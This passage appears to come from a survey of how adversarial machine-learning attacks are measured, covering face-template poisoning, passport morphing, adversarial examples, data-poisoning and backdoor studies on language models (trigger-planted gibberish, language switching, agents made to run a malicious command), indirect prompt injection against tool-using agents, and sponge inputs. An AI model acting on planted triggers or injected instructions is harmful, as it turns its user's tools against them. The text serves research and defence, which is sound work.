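Throughout the attack, the victim's false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate for other people hardly changed. The template kept the old images, so the system came to accept the attacker while still recognising the victim. In an earlier study, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), the system discarded old images. Lovisotto and colleagues put the victim's false rejection rate in that study at over 40% after five injections and over 90% after ten. The two studies also used different matchers and numbers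 of enrolled images, but much of the difference comes from whether the system discards old images. An attacker who wants lasting access has a reason to keep the victim able to log in, since a user who is locked out will probably enrol again and erase the backdoor.

Without knowledge of the network, the attacker succeeded in only about 15% of cases. Most attacks failed at the start because the system never accepted the disguised face, which happened in 85% of pairs. The system accepted some fakes but not enough in only 2% of pairs.

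Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, monitoring false alarms, would not help much here because the victim is rejected barely more often than before. Lovisotto and colleagues instead check the direction of each update. Poisoned images all pull the template towards the same person, while genuine variation is usually less consistent. This check caught over 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's own images. It also flagged 5–8% of legitimate updates, and 11–15% when the user was wearing glasses. An attacker who knew about the check might try to shift the template less directly.

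### One account in a system-wide average

Suppose a system has 10,000 users and an attacker poisons one account. In this made-up example, the attack does not affect how the system treats anyone else:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, all accounts and impostors | 1% | 1.0000009% |
| False rejection rate, all users | 5% | 5.006% |
| False acceptance rate on the victim's account, all impostors | 1% | 1.009% |
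| This attacker's acceptance rate on the victim's account | 1% | 90% |
| The victim's own false rejection rate | 5% | 65% |

The evaluator has to report the acceptance rate for the particular attacker and victim, along with the victim's false rejection rate. Separate figures for each account are not enough, because the third row still averages the attacker with 9,998 harmless people.

An operator doesn't know who the attacker is, but can compare each user's rejection rate with that user's history. This might reveal the attack in the table, but not the backdoor that still lets the victim in. Measuring how far each template has moved since enrolment can detect both, although ageing also moves templates. The operator could also compare each template with every other enrolled user and investigate the closest match, but this would find only attackers who have accounts.

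Averages over attackers can also be ambiguous. Biggio and colleagues report each victim's risk averaged over 39 attackers, so a rate of 50% could mean that half of them always get in or that all of them get in half the time. Lovisotto and colleagues count the attacker-victim pairs in which the attacker passes at least half the time, which is closer to what an account holder would want to know. Both studies include many pairs who look nothing alike, but a real attacker might choose a victim who resembles them and need fewer injections.

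### Photographs that match two people

In face morphing, the reference is corrupt from the start. Someone blends photographs of two people into one image, and one of those people submits it with a passport application. If the passport office accepts it, both can travel on the same genuine document. Ngan and Grother (2025) write in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that the threat exists wherever applicants can supply their own photographs. They note that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration checks.

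The usual false acceptance rate does not fit this attack. It measures how often a stranger matches someone else's photograph, but neither person is a stranger to a morph. Simply counting accepted comparisons doesn't work either, because the passport is only worth sharing if both people match. In this made-up example, the system accepts scores above 0.60:

| Morph | Applicant's score | Accomplice's score | Do both match? |
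|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.90 | No |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | Yes |

The system accepts six of the eight comparisons, or 75%, but only two of the four passports work for both people. The mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), which Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, introduced, is therefore 50%:

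MMPMR = number of morphs whose lowest contributor score exceeds the threshold / number of morphs

A morphing attack fails if the applicant doesn't match, whereas in template poisoning the owner's rejection is part of the damage. A joint count like MMPMR would also suit Lovisotto and colleagues' backdoor, because the attacker wants both themselves and the owner to have access.

A system can achieve a low MMPMR by rejecting everyone, as *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) warns. The relative morph match rate accounts for this by adding MMPMR to the share of genuine comparisons the system rejects, much as RIAPAR does for fakes.

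Border gates may take several images of each traveller, so a match can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a morph matches the applicant in eight of ten images and the accomplice in five of ten. One version of MMPMR counts a success if each person matches at least once, so this morph scores 1. Another multiplies the two shares and gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The fully mated version requires every image to match and gives 0. A published MMPMR is therefore hard to interpret without the version, the number of attempts and the threshold.

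### Morphing attack potential

A criminal whose passport photograph is a morph of two people's faces may encounter gates from several manufacturers. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) proposes a table in which the entry MAP[r, c] is the share of morphs that match both people in at least r attempts on at least c recognition systems.

They tested 5,748 morphs on four open-source systems, with ten gate images of each person. Each system's threshold let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors. Part of the table reads:

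| Successful attempts needed | At least 1 system | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reading down the table shows how reliably the morphs work, and reading to the right shows how many systems they work against. Which morphing tool does better can depend on the cell. One tool did better against one or two systems when up to seven matches were needed, and another did better against three or four systems.

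The percentages are low partly because the recognition systems were poor. Three of the four rejected 27–31% of genuine comparisons, far above the 5% limit in the European guidelines for border gates, so they would also have rejected many morphs for reasons unrelated to security. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using systems of similar, acceptable accuracy.

The MAP formula also counts systems separately for each person. If the applicant matched only on the first system and the accomplice only on the second, the morph would count towards MAP[1, 1] even though no single system accepts both. The table measures the morphs and does not identify which system failed. A border agency with one type of gate should measure MMPMR on that gate.

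Morphing attack potential became part of an international standard in August 2025. ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), applies it to images of faces, irises and fingers, and states that the evaluation "is not a security evaluation". The table covers only the morphs, systems and attempts tested, so a low result does not establish that a border is secure.

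### Catching morphs before they match

In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that leading developers' face recognition systems had become much better at recognising genuine users over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. A matcher has to tolerate normal changes in a person's appearance, and that tolerance can also let a morph through.

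Morph detectors are designed to identify morphed photographs. Single-image detectors examine only the submitted photograph, while differential detectors compare it with a trusted one, such as a live image from a border gate. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an evaluation with results up to January 2026, reports the share of morphs missed (MACER, a false negative rate) when the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine photographs (BSCER, a false positive rate).

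*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed over 88% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1%. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best of these detectors caught as many as 100% of morphs at that rate when trained on the same morphing software, but well below 40% when the software was unfamiliar. The best differential detectors caught 72–90% across different software. In the 2026 update, a leading differential detector caught about 72% at a 1% false positive rate.

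As with other fakes, evaluators should report results for each morphing tool separately. Ngan and Grother suggest setting the detection threshold according to how many cases the staff can investigate. An office that receives 10,000 genuine photographs a day would have to review 100 of them at a false positive rate of 1%, or 30 at 0.3%. At a border gate, a detector adds to the number of travellers wrongly refused. To offset this, they suggest that an agency could make the face matcher slightly less strict. That would let in more ordinary impostors and could also raise MMPMR, so the agency would need to test the detector and matcher together.

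Morphed photographs that have been printed and scanned can evade detectors and still work against face recognition systems. *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) tested eight single-image detectors on 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs that had been printed and scanned, as happens in some passport applications. The detectors' average equal error rate rose from 11% to 42%. One detector's rate rose from 5% to 78%, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its decisions would have cut the rate to 22%, so the printed images still contained useful information. The printed morphs remained highly effective against four face recognition systems.

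### Does enrolling a morph count as poisoning?

If poisoning is defined narrowly as changing the data a model learns from, a morphed passport photograph is a form of evasion, because it is a deceptive input that an official or a detector failed to reject. A passport office does not retrain the face recognition network when it stores a photograph, so the network treats everyone else exactly as before.

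At the border, however, neither traveller alters their face. The system makes its mistake because someone corrupted the reference photograph in advance. Each passport can be thought of as having its own small classifier, which decides whether a traveller is the holder and has the stored photograph as its entire training set. Lovisotto and colleagues similarly distinguish poisoning a network from poisoning a user's template. Other attacks also blur the boundary. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes one that uses flickering LED light during enrolment to plant a backdoor, and argues that it can count as morphing because it requires photographs of the attackers.

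It makes sense to classify the attack by the component under test. A morph is an evasion attack on the detector at the passport office, measured by MACER, and a poisoning attack on the reference used at the border, measured by MMPMR. For the whole process, an evaluator needs the share of morphs that pass the first check and then match both people. As with fake detectors and matchers, multiplying the two rates could mislead, because a blend that leaves fewer visible traces could also be a better or worse likeness. The evaluator should therefore follow the same morphs through both stages.

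## Altered images, backdoors and degraded training

Morph detectors and spam filters sort inputs into legitimate and malicious. Many other classifiers, such as those that identify objects in photographs or read handwritten digits, have no malicious class. If such a classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit", the mistake is a false negative for the stop sign class and a false positive for the speed limit class. For these classifiers, false negative and false positive rates therefore don't separate attacks on integrity from attacks on availability.

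### Any wrong answer or a particular one

With ten classes, there are nine ways to get an input wrong, so error specificity matters. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, introduced the term and distinguished error-generic attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from error-specific ones. Either kind can aim at many inputs or at one:

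| | Any wrong label will do | The attacker needs one particular label |
|---|---|---|
| Any road sign | Make the classifier useless | Make it read every sign as "speed limit" |
| One particular stop sign | Keep it from recognising that sign | Make it read that sign as "speed limit" |

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images of stop signs, and the classifier labels 70 of them "yield" and 30 "speed limit". The attack success rate is 100% if any error counts and 30% if only "speed limit" counts. The 30% probably understates the danger, because an attacker who wanted the "speed limit" label would have designed the changes to produce it. An evaluator therefore has to run a separate attack for each goal.

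### Robust accuracy and the smallest successful change

Attackers can often fool an image classifier by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers limit the size of the change to a number ε. A common limit is 8/255, which means that each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. For an image x with the true label y, the smallest successful change is

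d(x) = the smallest size of δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here f is the classifier and δ is the change. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, d(x) is zero. Robust accuracy is the height of the security evaluation curve at a given ε:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20 colour steps. Clean accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy at 8 steps is 40%, and the median smallest change is 5 steps. If the last image's value dropped from 20 to 7, robust accuracy would halve to 20% but the median would stay at 5.

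*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) defines the attack success rate as one minus robust accuracy, which also counts images that the model got wrong before the attack. The top model on the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so its attack success rate is 26.3% by this definition, but 21.3% among the images it originally classified correctly. Both definitions are legitimate, but comparing the rates from two studies is meaningless if each uses a different one.

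Robust accuracy also averages over classes. Suppose a test has ten classes of road sign with 100 images each, and an attack causes 100 errors, all on stop signs:

| | Stop signs | Nine other classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Correct under attack | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 100% | 90% |

A second model that made ten errors in each class would also have a robust accuracy of 90%, and a third that made 15 in each class would have 85%. The third model has the lowest overall robust accuracy, but it still recognises 85% of stop signs under attack, while the first recognises none. An evaluator who knows which class matters should report robust accuracy for that class, and otherwise can report the lowest robust accuracy of any class, much as the ISO measure for biometric systems uses the result for the worst type of fake. A table of true labels against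 predicted ones would also show what the model mistook the stop signs for.

### Weak attacks inflate the figure

Scionis and colleagues pointed out that measured robustness can be too high because an attack may miss changes that would have worked. Suppose allowed changes could fool the model on 600 of 1,000 images. True robust accuracy is 40%, but an attack that succeeds on only 450 of those images gives a measured figure of 55%. Most attacks search for changes by following the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. Some defences make gradients uninformative without removing the successful changes, so they raise measured robustness but leave the model as vulnerable as before.

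RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, some of which use gradients and some of which do not. An image counts as robust only if the model withstands all four. This is much harder to pass than a single attack, but it can still be too weak. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for each model. These results are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, as the ranking stood in April 2026:

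| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to the model in the first row. Under AutoAttack, it seems to improve robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but the improvement disappeared when the stronger attack used a smooth approximation of the operation to calculate the gradient. For Stable Neural ODE, the stronger attack included altered images made for the earlier model on which the defence was based. Stable Neural ODE would rank fifth by its AutoAttack score, but it is ranked 16th. For k-Winners-Take-All, the stronger attack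 only repeated standard attacks from new starting points. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack results for the last two defences as potentially unreliable, but not the result for MeanSparse, so a result without a warning may still be unreliable.

Corrections do not always reach later work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the MeanSparse model the most robust and gives the AutoAttack figure of 75.28%. The correction does not affect the paper's main subject, which is how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. On those images, the MeanSparse model's accuracy is 5.9 percentage points below the 99.5% of the best undefended model, so it makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Across the CIFAR-10 models tested at this limit, the average gap was 12.0 points against the best undefended model and 7.6 points against an undefended model with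 the same or a similar architecture. A buyer who expects few attacks might reasonably choose an undefended model, but needs to know each model's accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack to decide.

The software can weaken an attack too. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. For every image, they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, and drew a security evaluation curve for this combined "best attack". They then scored each implementation by its optimality:

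optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under its curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ε₀ is the size of change at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, the first term is 9. If the area under the best curve is 4 and the area under the implementation's curve is 6.5, the optimality is (9 − 6.5) / (9 − 4) = 2.5 / 5, or 50%.

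One version of the APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in its developers' code but about 26% in ART, a widely available library. ART restarted the search five times instead of once, so it used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes. With no limit on the size of the change, the two implementations succeeded on 100% and 98.8% of images, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

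An attack's success rate without a size limit is still a useful check on the attack. An attacker who can change an image completely can always fool the classifier, so a rate well below 100% means the attack is broken or unsuitable. One implementation reached only 38%. No attack in the comparison had an optimality of 100%, which supports Scionis and colleagues' practice of combining many attacks.

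### Three goals for poisoning

An attacker who can alter the training data may want to make the classifier worse in general, to cause an error on a chosen input, or to plant a backdoor:

| Attacker's goal | Main metric | Effect on clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Fall in accuracy on clean test data | Shows the damage directly |
| Error on a chosen input | Share of trials in which that input gets the wrong label | Hardly any |
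| Backdoor | Share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output | Little or none if the backdoor is well hidden |

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the first goal on handwritten digits. They found each poisoned image by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training on the clean and poisoned images together. The outer problem is to adjust the poison to maximize the trained classifier's loss, a smooth measure of error, on separate validation images. With 1,000 clean training images, poison that made up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error rate. Random wrong labels did far less damage, so an evaluator who simulated poisoning by shuffling labels would have underestimated the threat.

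In an error-specific version of the attack, they relabelled the 8s in the validation set as 3s and adjusted the poison to reduce the loss on that set. Less than 4% poison raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier labelled them as 3s. Errors on other digits hardly changed. If a tenth of the test images are 8s, overall accuracy falls by only about three percentage points. The useful metric here is the share of 8s classified as 3s, before and after poisoning.

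When an attack targets a single image, estimating its success rate requires poisoning the data and retraining the model for each of many target images. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers have often run too few trials. If the true success rate is 69%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten trials and 4.6 points with 100.

To create a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small patch or an unusual phrase, with the desired output. The evaluator adds the trigger to test inputs and counts how many produce that output. The evaluator should leave out inputs for which that output is correct. Otherwise, if the attacker wants every digit with a patch to be read as a 7, and a tenth of the test digits are 7s, a backdoor that doesn't work at all could appear to succeed 10% of the time.

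The attack success rate also needs to be reported with performance on clean images, since a model that labels every image a 7 would score 100% without having a backdoor. Testing the same triggered images on an unpoisoned model shows whether the patch causes errors simply by covering part of the image.

### Poisoning attacks under the same conditions

Published success rates for poisoning can be very high, but researchers have often measured them under conditions that suited the attack. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated the original tests of four attacks and then ran them all under common conditions, generally with 100 trials per test. The first two attacks aim at one chosen image, and the other two plant backdoors:

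| Attack | Original conditions | Partly retrained, known model | Partly retrained, unknown model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Partial retraining updated only the last layer of the network, using the poisoned data. "Known" means that the attacker had access to the network used in the test. Poisoned data made up 1% of the training data in all three common tests.

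The rates in the last column are close to what chance would produce. A model that misclassifies 10% of images, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels, gives the attacker's label in 1.1% of trials without any poisoning. The baseline for a targeted attack's success rate should therefore be the rate in the same trials with clean training data, not zero.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. The success rate of convex polytope fell from 88% to 19% when they used a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, which is standard practice. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when they flipped the target image from left to right. That matters for an attacker who wants a camera to misread a real object, because the camera will never record exactly the image the attacker prepared for.

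Poisoning can still be harmful despite these results. A newer attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26% of trials against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Another, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the model and 8.5% when the attacker did not. A single success rate describes these attacks poorly unless it is reported with the training procedure, the attacker's knowledge and the number of trials.

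### When the poisoner owns the data

Some people poison data to protect it. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposes adding invisible noise to personal photographs before posting them online, so that companies cannot usefully train models on them but people can still use them normally. Muñoz-González and colleagues chose poison that increased the classifier's error, whereas this noise reduces the error on the protected photographs during training. The model can fit the photographs by relying on the noise, so it learns little about what they depict. The aim is for a model trained on them to do no better than random guessing on ordinary images.

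Researchers call this an availability attack because it lowers accuracy across the board, which matches the NIST description of availability poisoning. But the "attacker" is protecting their own photographs, and the "victim" may be a company using them without permission, so a fall in test accuracy that harms the company is a success for the owner. Test accuracy can be the metric for both, provided the report states whose goal it measures.

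The comparison needs more care, since a company rarely trains on one person's photographs alone. In this made-up example, 10% of the training photographs belong to people who want to protect them:

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All photographs, none protected | 95.0% |
| All photographs, 10% protected | 94.2% |
| Only the other 90% | 94.2% |

The protected photographs contributed nothing, since the company would have done equally well without them, even though the drop in accuracy of just 0.8 percentage points makes the attack look like a failure. The right baseline for the owner is therefore the last row, not random guessing. For face recognition, average accuracy may not matter at all, and the owner would want to know how often the model recognises them in new, unprotected photographs.

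Owners are also at a disadvantage because they act first. *Unlearnable Examples* assumes that they can add noise only once, when they upload the photographs. The company trains later and can try any method of removing the noise or learning despite it. A test against ordinary training can therefore exaggerate the protection, just as a weak attack exaggerates robust accuracy. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) raises this objection and proposes "learnable examples" to get around the protection. Work on unlearnable data has continued, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) cites versions for text, music, medical images and graphs.

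### Gibberish after a trigger

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, to which almost anyone can contribute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many documents an attacker would need to plant. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or parts of words).

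The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This is a denial of service, which violates availability because the user gets no usable answer. If one request in 100,000 contained the trigger and every one of them failed, the service would still answer 99.999% of requests as usual. A test of general performance would miss the attack, so Souly and colleagues measured it as a backdoor by comparing the model's output with and without the trigger.

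They scored the output by perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token tᵢ given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely ones. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they noticed the text getting worse. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size.

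Souly and colleagues chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training. Other backdoors, such as obeying harmful requests, often become measurable only after further training. So the experiment is better evidence about how many documents it takes to plant a behaviour than about a realistic denial of service. Estimating how many users would lose the service would also require knowing how often the trigger reaches their inputs, for example through a prompt injection hidden in a web page.

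Perplexity suits backdoors that produce gibberish, but it could miss one that switches a model from English to German, because fluent German is easy to predict. For that backdoor, the researchers reported the share of outputs that switched language after the trigger (attack success rate) and the share that did not switch without it (clean accuracy). They also reported the share that did not switch after a phrase resembling the trigger (near-trigger accuracy). A low near-trigger accuracy would mean that users could set off the backdoor by accident, which makes it easier to discover. A few extremely unpredictable outputs could also raise the average increase in perplexity even if most prompts produced normal text, a problem that a success rate avoids.

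### Counting poisoned documents

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the model with 13 billion parameters and up to 0.0035% for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. When Souly and colleagues trained existing models further with a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect. They concluded that the number of poisoned examples measures attack strength better than the percentage, which makes attacks on larger models look harder than they are.

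This is probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against what it learns from the poisoned ones. Similarly, in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, ten messages changed a rare word's score far more than a common word's.

General degradation is different, because ordinary performance depends on all the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed an approximate power law:

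(perplexity with poison / perplexity without) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the model responded smoothly to poison, a would normally be 2, because a small ε would move its parameters a distance proportional to ε, and near the best clean model the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data could explain this. Whatever the exact value of a, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage in a larger collection, so the percentage of poisoned text is the natural measure for this goal. With a = 1.5, for instance, ten times as much text would cut the damage by a factor of about 32.

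Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users without the instruction, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

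Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model cannot tell which goes with German. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, so the model can learn that German goes with the name. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German rate was zero when none or all were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A defender who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong.

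The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples mixed with 20,000 clean ones made a model adopt a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%. An evaluator needs to report the numbers of both poisoned and clean examples, and how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, because neither the count nor the percentage of poisoned examples fully describes the strength of such an attack.

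The number required also depends on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model run a malicious command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data to carry out tasks. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. On a standard test without the trigger, the model never produced the command, and it scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tasks.

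Those success rates are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The 32-attempt rates are reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success, but they are not comparable with single-attempt rates. The attack's strength depends on the number of attempts as well as the amount of poison.

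When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. That is ten times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. The two studies tested different behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. But the comparison is still a reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold.

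The number of poisoned documents in the training data also doesn't measure the work of getting them there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a web page poisoned through posted comments has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training data. An attacker therefore has to poison about n / 0.0013 pages to get n documents into that data. That is about 190,000 pages for 250 documents, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting, and about 1.9 million pages for 2,500 documents.

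## Language models attacked in use: hijacked agents, slow answers and false refusals

A poisoned web page can change a language model only if it gets into the training data, but it can also mislead a trained model that reads it while working for a user. Attacks on a model in use are a form of evasion and can violate integrity or availability.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found few evasion attacks on the availability of learning components. They suspected that attackers who could not influence training had easier ways to deny service. Language models have since made the learning component a better target. Two inputs of the same length can require vastly different amounts of computation, and many models have safety filters that an attacker can try to set off. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material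 that a model reads, under availability, integrity and privacy.

### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser. An attacker may try to hijack an agent by putting instructions in an email or hotel listing that it will read while working for its user. The model receives both the user's request and the email or listing as text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data, so it may use the user's tools to do what the attacker asks.

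Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test for these attacks with four simulated settings. They paired every user task, such as paying a bill, with every attacker goal in the same setting, such as sending money to the attacker:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
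| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 |

They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

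A made-up example shows why all three are necessary:

| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows some injected instructions | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Refuses every task | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work whenever it finds an injection | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores most injections and carries on | 80% | 76% | 2% |

The second agent has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The third is just as secure and works well when nobody attacks it, but anyone who can send the user an email can stop it from working. Its designer has prevented the integrity violation by allowing an availability violation, which shows up only in utility under attack.

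Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report 100% minus utility under attack as the "untargeted attack success rate". For the first agent this would be 40%, although the agent fails 20% of tasks without any attack. The two utility measures also weight the settings differently. Banking accounts for 16% of the user tasks but 23% of the test cases, so an agent that could do only banking tasks would score higher under attack even if the attacks had no effect.

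A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user tasks. If an agent achieves 40% of them when asked directly and 20% through injection, the attack achieves about half of what the agent can do.

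Attack success rates can also leave out partial successes. One attacker goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0%, but the agent often completed one of the two tasks. An evaluator who cares about leaked information should score the leak separately.

Filters that detect injections can greatly reduce utility. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a standard attack from under 10% to zero, but its false alarms also cut benign utility, the share of tasks completed when no injections are present, from 89.5% to 54.4%. A stronger attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter, more than the standard attack had achieved without one.

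A measured attack success rate of zero still leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist injections and tested it on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. One version had an attack success rate of 0.91% and completed 32% of user tasks under attack, while another had rates of 0.00% and 28%. These percentages are consistent with 330 test cases, which would make the difference in attack success only three cases. With no successes in 330 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9% at the 95% confidence level.

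### Inputs that soak up energy and time

Text that takes a lot of computation to process can overload a language model, just as such packets can overload a network detector. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. To their knowledge, these were the first denial-of-service attacks on the machine-learning part of a system.

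They kept the length of the input fixed, so the extra cost came from its content. Unfamiliar strings break into more tokens than ordinary words do. One 16-letter word takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with a typing error. Long outputs add to the cost because a translation model runs again for every token it writes. These are some of the increases over natural text of the same length, measured on a graphics processor:

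| Task and input length | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, 15 characters | 1.06× | 1.11× | 0.92× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 characters | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to German translation, 15 characters | 1.55× | 27.8× | 24.2× |

Random text is a useful baseline because it takes no skill to produce. It caused about half as large an increase as a sponge example in the pronoun task, but very little increase in translation. The first row shows that energy use can rise slightly without any delay, so an evaluator needs to measure both energy and delay.

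Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service. A 50-character input raised the response time from an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary inputs to a maximum of 6 seconds, a 6,000-fold increase. They sent one request at a time to limit the disruption, so the result doesn't show how long other users would have to wait during a real attack.
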